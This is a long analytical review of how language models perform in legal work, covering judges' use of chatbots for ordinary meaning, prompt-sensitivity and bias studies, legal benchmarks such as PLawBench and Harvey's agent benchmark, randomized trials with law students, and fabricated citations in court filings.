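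James Snell installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's yard, and a child's injury on it led to a lawsuit. Snell's insurance covered landscaping, so the parties argued about whether installing a trampoline was landscaping. The court didn't have to decide, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment. But Judge Newsom had already spent hours on the question. Dictionaries gave him no single test, and when he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping but couldn't explain why.

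Newsom's law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its broad definition included changes made for "aesthetic or practical purposes". Asked directly whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT said it could be. Google's Bard said it depended on the definition and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

In a concurring opinion, Newsom proposed that judges consider using models alongside dictionaries, not as a replacement for judgment. In retrospect, he thought only the general question about meaning was appropriate. He also thought judges should try several prompts and models and report them all. He accepted that a judge could shop around for a convenient answer, but pointed out that judges can do that with dictionaries too.

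Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided in September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The wording of the 30 answers varied, but nearly all of them involved bodily force or a physical object such as handcuffs. Newsom compared this to asking people in the street, who would also use different words for the same basic idea. Precedent still required the court to uphold the longer sentence.

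*Deleon* shows that one model can give consistent answers when the question stays the same. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the wording. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed that the policy covered the loss, or whether it disagreed that the policy did not cover it.

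Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same decision under all nine wordings of the question. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute under the plainest wording, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to a stopped clock. They warn that a party could go "prompt shopping" for the wording that gives the answer it wants.

The headline figure makes the better models look less stable than they were. Fourteen of the 15 models were open models, most of them small, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. The other, GPT-4, gave the same decision under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes (91%). Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that a policy does not cover a loss, would also confuse people. The human participants were not asked that question, so it's unclear how consistent they would have been.

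GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the most favorable cutoff, its answers to the plainest question matched the human majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of its odd mistakes involved an artist who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage under her policy for "escape of water", but only 17% of people did.

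GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the framing of a question affects leading models less than small ones, and that the leading models' answers agree with people's to some extent but are still sometimes implausible.

Carissa Chen ran a larger test, sending 16 commercial models more than 800,000 queries about 100 questions of historical interpretation. According to Harvard Law School, Chen found that a model's answer could change within months, and that an irrelevant sentence such as "Red is the best color in the world" could affect whether it called a tomato a vegetable. Chen argues that an ordinary reader would answer more consistently. That seems likely for the question about tomatoes, but less likely for one about trampolines.

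At the event where Chen presented this work, Newsom repeated that judges should not ask a model to settle the final question in a case. Joel Erickson, who helped design the experiments, expected general questions about meaning to produce the same instability. Chen suggested a more modest use, in which agreement among many models and prompts would help courts identify words whose meaning is clear, though this would be useful mostly in cases where courts need the least help.

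Pruss and Allen (2025) object in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge must still make discretionary choices to get evidence from a model about how people use words, and more stable answers would not resolve this objection. Supporters hope that such evidence will make interpretation more objective by replacing the judge's own choices. In *Snell*, however, someone had to decide that "landscaping" was the word that mattered, whether to mention the trampoline, which models to ask, and what to do when ChatGPT and Bard differed. A judgment that cited only ChatGPT's definition would leave out these choices and make the definition look like a fact about English.

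Newsom proposes disclosure, which worked fairly well in his own case. He printed every question and answer, so readers can see that Bard was less sure than ChatGPT. But disclosing a choice does not justify it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a trampoline is landscaping assumes that one correct answer exists. A judge would ordinarily compare several plausible readings, consider the policy behind each and defend the one she chose.

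Pruss and Allen also make a political objection. They argue that even if a model's output perfectly reflected how most people understand a word, nobody has given those people the authority to decide what the law means. The objection applies equally to surveys, which sometimes appeal to textualist judges, who give priority to the words of a law. A textualist could answer that legislators and contracting parties chose ordinary words so that ordinary people would understand them. This answer is persuasive for "landscaping" in an insurance policy, but much less so for "good cause", which requires a decision rather than a description of how people talk.

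### Irrelevant facts about the parties

A model could also be inconsistent by treating similar people differently. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. They covered 65 details and left out cases where a detail might legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

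Changing one of these details changed the sentence in roughly one case in six. Some of these changes were random noise, which persists even when a model's randomness setting is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for details that consistently moved sentences in one direction. With 96 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if a model ignored every irrelevant fact. In the main test, 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

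Models were generally more lenient toward women when a defendant's sex affected the outcome, and harsher toward people registered in rural areas when household registration did. Researchers have found both patterns in human courts, so the models may have learned them from court judgments. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately also showed more bias, as one would expect if they were copying the courts. But the models also reacted to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so court records can't be the only source of their bias.

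The level of the court was among the features with the strongest effects. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model might treat a case as worse than its facts suggested. That would still be an error, since the facts were the same, but a different kind from punishing a defendant for being poor.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, which is too inaccurate for any court to use. Tu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 suggest that newer models are far more accurate, but those tests did not vary the parties' characteristics. Hu and colleagues found no sign that later or larger models were fairer, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did not do significantly better than the others.

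The experiments on sympathetic victims and prestige in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* used simpler stories. In one, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate breaks it, although the student behaves the same way in both versions. The five models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

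In another story, employees sue a company for discrimination. Human decision-makers made prestigious companies pay about three times as much as ordinary ones, while the models made them pay 1.6 to 3 times as much. The gap may not be pure bias, since a court can have reasons to order a richer company to pay more. The variation within a single model was more troubling, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

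The models did better than people in one respect. People think less of a sexual assault victim who had first consented to some intimacy, but the two versions of GPT-5 rated her the same either way. However, both ratings were at or near the top of the scale, which could have hidden a small difference. Each result comes from only about ten answers per model, and the human figures come from earlier studies with different stories, so the comparisons are rough.

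### How consistent human judges are

Human judges are less consistent than critics of models sometimes assume. The same paper cites research on Israeli parole boards in which about 65% of prisoners succeeded right after a food break, but the rate fell to nearly zero before the next break. Critics of that research attribute at least part of the pattern to the order in which the boards heard cases. The paper also cites research in which the roll of loaded dice influenced the sentences that legal professionals proposed, and research in which asylum judges were less likely to grant an application if they had just granted the previous one.

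Judges also disagree after careful thought. In *Deleon*, Judge Robin Rosenbaum counted at least five federal appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving orders to find that a robber "physically restrained" someone. Five others, including her own, do not, and another weighs five factors. A robber's sentence can therefore depend on the state where the robbery happened, even though all of these courts apply the same wording.

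Courts disagree considerably about a phrase on which 30 answers from three models largely agreed. But a defendant can find out in advance which reading applies, and Rosenbaum cited the split in arguing that her court should reconsider. A business that asks GPT-5 about breaking a contract has no comparable way of knowing that Claude would have advised the opposite.

### One model in thousands of cases

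Suppose 1,000 tenants miss the deadline to appeal because of a clerk's error, and 60% of judges would excuse them. If the courts assign judges at random, about 600 tenants get their appeal and 400 don't, which is unfair to the 400. If every court instead used one model that always gave the same answer, either all 1,000 tenants would get their appeal or none would.

The model might be no worse than the human judges on average, but using it would be like picking one judge at random to decide every case. If a higher court later ruled that a clerk's error is good cause, the human judges would have wrongly turned away about 400 tenants, while the model would have wrongly turned away either none or all 1,000. The same applies to values that nobody deliberately chose. If thousands of businesses took GPT-5's advice in the breach experiment, they would all be following Holmes's view of breach, probably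 without knowing it.

Uniformity also removes the open disagreement that can prompt a higher court to step in. If every court gave the same wrong answer, lawyers might advise tenants not to appeal.

Uniformity has advantages, though. Treating like cases alike is part of what people mean by justice, and a court could test one model on hundreds of versions of the tenant's story more easily than it could test hundreds of judges. A court that found a mistake could then correct it for every later case. But a developer's update could also change the answer for every later case, without a new law or precedent to explain why.

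Rizner recommends checking important advice with several models, and suggests that companies name a "model of record" in their contracts if they expect to rely on AI. Checking would have exposed the disagreement about breach, but it works less well when models agree for bad reasons. Patel and colleagues cite research in which different companies' models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, probably because they learn from much of the same text. A tenant who asked five chatbots how much notice her landlord must give her would probably hear "24 hours" from all five, but together they would be closer to one independent opinion than to five.

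## Whether models know how courts, agencies and law firms work in practice

A tenant could get the same correct account of "good cause" from five chatbots and still not know which form the court requires, which legal aid office covers her town, or whether the landlord's lawyer would rather settle than argue. Answering those questions takes institutional knowledge, which can be divided into three kinds according to where it is found. A model could lack each kind for a different reason.

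| Kind | What the tenant might need | Where it is | How a model could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written but local | The appeal form, the fee, the legal aid office for her county | Websites and leaflets of courts, agencies and charities | By searching the web |
| Learned by practice | Whether this judge forgives a clerk's error, what the landlord's lawyer will accept | The memories of people who work in that court | Only if someone records it |
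| Held in files | The printed notice, her lease, her emails to the landlord | Her own papers or her lawyer's case file | By reading the files |

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge aren't fixed. A lawyer who appears before Poland's National Appeal Chamber learns that one member usually hears a case alone, but the Chamber also publishes how often this happens in its annual report, where a model with a search tool could find it. Some tests also combine different kinds of knowledge. LexGenius grouped several abilities under "judicial practice", and DeepSeek-R1's results on them differed widely.

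### Sending people to the right local service

Steenhuis (2025) warns in *That's So FETCH* that people who need legal help but contact the wrong service may miss a deadline, or lose their housing or custody of their children, while they wait for the right one.

In November 2026, Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures published the Access to Justice Benchmark (Vals AI, *Qwen 3.8 Max*), which tests how well models could serve as a first point of contact for people seeking legal help. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), legal aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios under the laws of California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia, and the published results use half of them. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The tested model could ask follow-up questions and search the web, and an automated grader scored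 the exchange against a rubric.

The 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referring people to a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help center.

Lack of access to the information can't fully explain this, because the models could search for it. Many seem to have given general resources instead. Of the 23 models, 21 included national legal directories in at least 70% of their final answers. Vals AI's experts caution that a directory may leave people to work out which of the listed programs serves their area. A tenant who is already two days late could easily lose a third day doing this.

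Models may refer people to a national directory because search engines rank it above a small charity's website, or because the charity lists the counties it serves only in a document that is hard to find. They may also have learned in training that a directory is a safe answer, since it is rarely wrong. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by putting the correct local page in the prompt. If the referrals improved, search would be the main problem. If the model still recommended the directory, the tendency would come from training, and better retrieval wouldn't fix it.

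The overall scores partly hide the models' weakness at referrals. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94% and Wonder Full with 74.68%, though Vals AI considers the three too close to separate. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI set for a dependable first contact. Qwen's total is so close to the range of scores for legal explanations that referrals probably count for much less than everything else. If so, a model could pass 80% by explaining the law a little better while still sending most people to a directory.

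Models have done better on questions about one government program. Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench tests them on getting and keeping SNAP, the American food assistance program, using scenarios and criteria that policy experts validated. On Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page, Claude Opus 5 scores 77%, Wonder Full 74% and Gemini 4 Argon 70%. These scores are closer to those for explaining the law than to those for local referrals, perhaps because SNAP's main rules are national and many websites describe them. They don't measure whether a model knows how a particular benefits office works in practice, such as which documents it tends to lose.

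Neither test seems to have a human baseline, and the result would depend heavily on who provided it. A worker at the self-help center in the tenant's own courthouse would probably get nearly every referral right, but a good lawyer from another state might do no better than the models. Many people have access to neither. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, according to EconoTimes.

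The same study found that legal aid organizations turned away 49% of requests, so even a correct referral may end in a refusal. Hotline workers learn by practice which office has room for another eviction case in a given month, and a rubric that names the right office would not include that information. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, observe that benchmark researchers frequently assume models can improve access to justice. The referral scores are a good reason to test that assumption separately from legal reasoning.

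### Procedure and strategy in Chinese legal practice

*PLawBench*, from January 2026, tests more of what happens in a lawyer's office. Its 850 questions come from Chinese court judgments, records of consultations and complex cases from law firms. Thirty-nine legal experts, all of whom had passed the national qualification exam, wrote the questions and reference answers, and each question took an average of three hours. The rubrics contain about 12,500 criteria in six dimensions:

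- identifying the issues and the important facts
- legal reasoning
- applying legal knowledge in context
- procedural and strategic awareness
- constructing claims, defenses and remedies
- complying with professional norms

Of these dimensions, procedural and strategic awareness is the closest to institutional knowledge, but the main results give scores only for three tasks, not for each dimension. In the 60 consultation questions, a client tells a vague or emotional story and omits facts that decide the case, and the model earns points by asking about them. The 750 case analyses start from clearer facts. In the 40 drafting tasks, the model receives a client's disorganized account, with unreasonable demands and misused legal terms, and must write a plaintiff's or defendant's document. Drafting depends most on procedure and strategy, but its score also covers the claims and the form of the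 document, so it is only a rough proxy.

| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.57% | 66.37% | 68.58% |
| GPT-5 | 78.71% | 62.92% | 68.54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.17% | 64.95% | 66.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.92% | 68.00% | 62.27% |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.76% | 67.17% | 53.38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.12% | 64.01% | 46.48% |

Of the 24 models, 21 did worse on drafting than on case analysis. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were also the three best at drafting. If drafting is a fair proxy for skill in procedure and strategy, many models were weak in these areas at the start of 2026, but some of the strongest weren't.

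GPT-5.2's drafting score may be wrong, however. Its separate scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents are 58.25% and 63.42%, which average about 60.8%, not the published 68.58%. For other models, the two scores average to the published figure. If the separate scores are correct, GPT-5.2 was weaker at drafting than at analysis, and GPT-5 should rank first overall.

Nearly every model did worse when drafting for plaintiffs than for defendants. The researchers blame "blind compliance", meaning that models draft the lawsuit a client asks for even if the client has no right to sue or has picked the wrong court. If the tenant wanted to sue the clerk who gave her the wrong date, a compliant model would write the complaint. A lawyer would first check whether she can sue a court clerk over such a mistake, and would probably steer her back to the appeal.

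That explanation is plausible, but plaintiffs' documents may also be harder to write. A plaintiff has to choose whom to sue, where, and for how much, while a defendant mostly responds to those choices. The researchers' error analysis covers six models and records only whether each one made a given kind of mistake, not how often. An easy test of the explanation would be to tell models to check standing and jurisdiction before drafting. If the errors disappeared, that would mean the models knew the procedure but failed to use it, and a law firm could fix the problem by always including that instruction.

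Other mistakes seem to come more from missing information. No model earned more than 54% of the points for citing the right statutes in the case analyses, and GPT models sometimes cited repealed statutes. Access to current law should help with these errors, as it should have helped the models in the Indian study that supplied no usable cases.

Only the client knows some of the facts a lawyer needs, and no search tool can find them. In the consultation test, GPT-5.2 got almost 80% of the points for drawing out these facts, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, so models have become better at this. But the answers came from written scenarios, and a real client might be too embarrassed to answer the same question truthfully.

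PLawBench has no human baseline for these tasks. Legal experts graded a sample of the models' answers, but their grades were used only to choose a model as the grader. That grader, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the models tested. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.861 on consultation and 0.715 on drafting, so the drafting results are less reliable. The jurisdiction rules and standing requirements in the rubrics are also written law, and a Chinese litigator knows things about a local court that no rubric for a nationwide test would include.

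### Working from a client's files

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has built a test of work that depends on a client's files. The company has a large financial stake in how lawyers see such work. In September 2026, investors valued it at $15.5 billion, and one of its founders said its annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*).

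*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each imitates an assignment from a partner to a junior lawyer. The model gets an instruction averaging about fifty words and a folder of documents, some irrelevant, and must produce a document the partner could review.

One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party certain rights if the company gets a new owner. The partner asks for a memo on the risks these provisions create. The folder holds eight important contracts and other documents, such as an annual report and a pay plan. The model has to find, for example, that one license would stop being exclusive after the sale and that the contracts define a change of control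 inconsistently. It must then rate each risk, add up the possible losses and recommend what to do.

The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the benchmark's designers planted in the documents. A model passes the task only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because an omitted risk could change the deal's economics or come to light after the deal closes.

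### Why nearly perfect work usually fails

The all-pass rate falls so far below the share of criteria met because every criterion is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 97% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 50 is:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

So it would pass about 22% of such tasks. Small changes in the first number have a large effect on the result:

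| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 90% |

The current leaderboard has the same pattern. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, without internet access. These are some of its results from 19 November:

| Model | Criteria met | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
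| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon passed more tasks than it would have if its errors were independent. Harvey's tasks have about 60 criteria on average, and a model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's errors must therefore cluster in some tasks, or it must have passed mostly tasks with short rubrics. Clustering is likely, because the designers break each planted issue into several criteria. In the software company task, a model that overlooks one issue could miss as many as nine criteria.

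The type of error affects how a lawyer has to check the work. Scattered small errors would force the lawyer to reread every line, while an overlooked contract calls for a different check, such as comparing the memo against a list of the files. The published averages don't show which type is more common.

The percentages make the ranking look more certain than it is. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Muse Ember is two or three tasks out of 120. Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5% of the tasks, although it leads the Vals Index, a combined measure of finance, coding, legal and tax work. Vals AI doesn't explain this. Under all-pass grading, one recurring habit that breaks one criterion per task could explain the low score, even if a partner would barely notice the habit.

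Grading errors also compound across criteria. Two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade every answer, and the all-pass rate is the average of their results. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria an answer meets, a flawless memo with 60 criteria would pass only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). The rubrics can be wrong too. Before this round of testing, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy, any one of which would make its task impossible to pass.

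Vals AI and Harvey seem to have published no human baseline, so it is unclear how much of this is due to weaknesses in the models. Gemini 4 Argon would be nearly as good as experienced associates if they passed 30% of the tasks, but far behind if they passed 90%. Vals AI's 2025 study of legal research included lawyers' scores but did not involve work on client files.

Higher scores on Harvey's benchmark also need careful interpretation. An open model that its developers had trained further reportedly reached an all-pass rate of 30.3% in November 2026. That is higher than Gemini 4 Argon's rate, but the two models may have taken different versions of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a separate version in July, also with 120 private tasks, and Vals AI warns that its own results are not comparable with that version's. Grupen and colleagues intend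 the public tasks and their criteria to be used for training models as well as testing them. A model trained on them may have learned what Harvey's rubrics reward as well as how to do the work.

Harvey's own interests could affect the benchmark too. LawSites (2026) notes that a market participant built it, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the benchmark ranks, among the contributors. It's hard to say which way this would bias the results, because Harvey could benefit from high scores, which would suggest that AI is ready for law firms, or from low ones, which would suggest that firms need more than a general-purpose model. The choice of tasks is a more obvious concern, since they represent the work of large firms, which are natural customers for Harvey, and not the eviction cases a legal aid office handles.

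Mercor's APEX-Agents tests models on tasks from law, investment banking and consulting. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists its own versions of this test and Harvey's as separate entries. An average over all three professions can't show how well a model does the legal tasks, so APEX-Agents would add much to Harvey's results only with separate scores for those tasks and lawyers' scores on the same tasks.

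Even so, meeting about 96% of the criteria is good evidence that models can use what is in a file. It also suggests that they know some conventions of large firms, because the short instructions leave the model to work out much of what a deal memo should contain. The firm may have to supply more specific expectations. The company charter that Nyarko's team drafted satisfied specialists only after the team supplied an industry template, which a firm would normally have in its files.

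Harvey's folders contain everything the task requires, but real folders are often incomplete. For example, a tenant may never have given her lawyer the printed notice. A junior lawyer who noticed it was missing would phone her, but the models in Vals AI's version can only read, search and edit files and run commands. A model could still write "ask the client for the notice" in its memo and get credit under a rubric, but only if the task's designers had left something out on purpose, as PLawBench's designers did.

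### What only practice teaches

Retrieval and file access can't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded. Rubrics have the same limit, because they contain only what an expert managed to write down, and anything an expert can write in a rubric could also go in a prompt. A high score on a test graded with a rubric therefore doesn't show that a model has the knowledge a housing lawyer gains from ten years in one courtroom.

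Software could recover some of this from court records. If small formulas can predict most bail decisions in one Texas county, a model could probably use a judge's past orders to estimate how often that judge excuses late filings, provided the court makes the orders available and there are enough similar cases. Negotiating practices are harder to recover because parties usually keep settlements private. A court file may show that the landlord withdrew an objection, but not that the tenant offered a moving-out date in return.

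Lawyers also apply what they learn from one client's case to another's, which models with file access may not do. A lawyer who has negotiated against the same landlord's lawyer in twenty cases can use that experience to help a new tenant without revealing earlier clients' secrets. A model that reads only that tenant's file has no record of those negotiations. A firm could let the model search all twenty files, but it would then have to make sure that the model didn't disclose one client's confidential information in another's case. A lawyer could instead write the model a short note on how the opponent negotiates, leaving out the clients' details, which would be safer and might be nearly as useful.

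Such a note would become less useful if it spread widely. If every tenant learned from a chatbot that this lawyer always drops the objection in exchange for an early moving-out date, the lawyer would soon notice that they all opened with the same offer, and might start asking for more. A judge's habit of forgiving clerks' errors is less likely to change when many people know about it, though it ends when the judge retires.

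Court clerks' decisions could provide a fairly objective test of practical knowledge, because clerks accept or reject filings every day and researchers wouldn't have to infer the outcomes from an opinion. Researchers could collect real filings from one courthouse and ask a local paralegal, a lawyer from another state and a model which ones the clerk's office had rejected. The lawyer and the model would predict twice, with and without the court's published rules. If the paralegal still did better than the lawyer when both had the rules, the gap would roughly measure what people learn by practicing in that courthouse. If the model trailed the paralegal but matched the lawyer, it would lack only the local knowledge that any newcomer to that court lacks.

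## Using models as assistants and as decision-makers

A paralegal in the tenant's courthouse could correct a model's draft wherever it got the local practice wrong. This is the usual argument for supervised use, in which a qualified person reviews the model's work and takes responsibility for it. The argument holds only if the reviewer notices what is wrong or missing, and if reviewing takes less time than doing the work from scratch.

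One researcher who has tested this argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that people had been using the wrong benchmark. The researcher thinks the test should be whether lawyers with AI do better than comparable lawyers without it, not how well the AI performs alone.

### Randomized trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Some law students worked with GPT-4 and others without it, and all their work was graded blind. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

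Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. The 127 participants came from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tasks included emailing a client, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint.

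LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five. According to *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of evidence on AI and work, Vincent mainly made students faster, especially the less skilled ones, while o1-preview mainly made their analysis deeper and clearer.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer trial, from April 2026, in which about 100 students worked through one problem in stages. Half could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the rest only at the end. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the stages:

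1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a statement of an unfamiliar rule. Those with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner.
2. Everyone answered six questions from memory. The students who had used AI understood the rule no worse than the others, which the researchers had not expected.
3. Everyone applied the rule to a client's facts without AI. The students who had used it earlier did better.
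4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise that last memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' own reasoning. A simpler explanation for the third result is that students could consult the memos they had written in the first stage, and the AI group's memos were better.

The fourth result is also uncertain, because nobody revised without AI for comparison. A memo that scored very high partly by luck would probably score lower after revision, with or without AI. If AI did cause the decline, it matters most for people like the experienced housing lawyer, whose first draft is already good and who might let a model remove the details that made it good.

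### Reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles

The most informative trial comes from a court's workload. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment after checking the papers. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. Court staff manually review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, although they have more than a dozen statutory requirements to verify.

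Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a sample of 92 requests, six had a defect of the most serious kind, and the court rejected none of the six for that reason.

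The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, copies passages, checks that they appear in the file, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed twelve cases, with or without the assistant. The table shows the share of decisions that matched trained annotators' answers.

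| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
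| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% |

The students with the assistant were also about 26% faster. Both gains were largest in tasks that required searching many pages for one fact. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and students found only half of the defects in that task with or without the assistant, though there were only six to find.

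Accuracy improved least on the last requirement, and only barely, but fewer of the errors harmed defendants and more harmed creditors. A mismatch came up 18 times, and it usually means that the creditor is asking for too much. Students alone caught 11 of these, and students with the assistant caught 17, but the assisted students also rejected four or five more requests that were fine. As a result, fewer defendants would have owed money that the creditor had never properly claimed, and a few more creditors would have had to file again.

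The averages also show how much the human reviewers added. The accuracy of a person working with a model depends on two habits:

accuracy together = (share the model gets right × share of those the person keeps) + (share it gets wrong × share of those the person corrects)

Students using the assistant were 93.7% accurate, compared with 92.7% for the assistant alone, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Catching just half would have raised accuracy to about 96.4% if the students had changed nothing else, so they must also have overruled at least about 3% of the assistant's correct recommendations.

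On closed questions like these, then, the model made up for people's shortcomings more than they made up for its shortcomings. Court staff might add more than the students did if they have months of experience, or less if they have four minutes per case instead of the students' ten. None of the requirements involved weighing two legitimate interests, so the trial can't show whether a supervisor would improve a model's assessment of "good cause".

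### When reviewers miss a model's errors

Invented citations provide the best record of lawyers failing to check a model's work, because a lawyer could have caught each one by looking it up. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin tracks court decisions about them in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. That is an increase of about five cases a day.

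The count doesn't show how often lawyers miss an invented case. It includes people who represented themselves, it leaves out fakes that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Part of the growth may also come from judges learning to look for invented cases. Still, the growth shows that publicity about the first cases wasn't enough to prevent more.

Legal research tools that use retrieval still produce false content. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found it in 17% to 33% of their answers. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced public defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of its answers, including failures to deal with a nuanced legal context. The defenders spotted these problems because they knew the field, but a tenant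 relying on the same tool would lack that knowledge.

Decision-makers miss invented authorities too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court noticed that some decisions did not exist. The trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. In Quebec, an arbitrator dismissed a claim in an award that cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. The Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026. Although the arbitrator had formally been in charge throughout, the court reasoned that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by resting the decision on such sources, as Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026) report in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*.

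Judges have responded quite differently to another kind of software, which some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on these risk scores, found that they have at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions. The first field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on its main outcomes. The review found no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut.

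These findings are compatible because ignoring a score takes less effort than checking a draft. A judge who sees a bail defendant already has an opinion and can easily set the score aside, though that isn't necessarily good judgment, since the score may be right. A draft judgment saves hours of work, but checking it properly takes up some of the time saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

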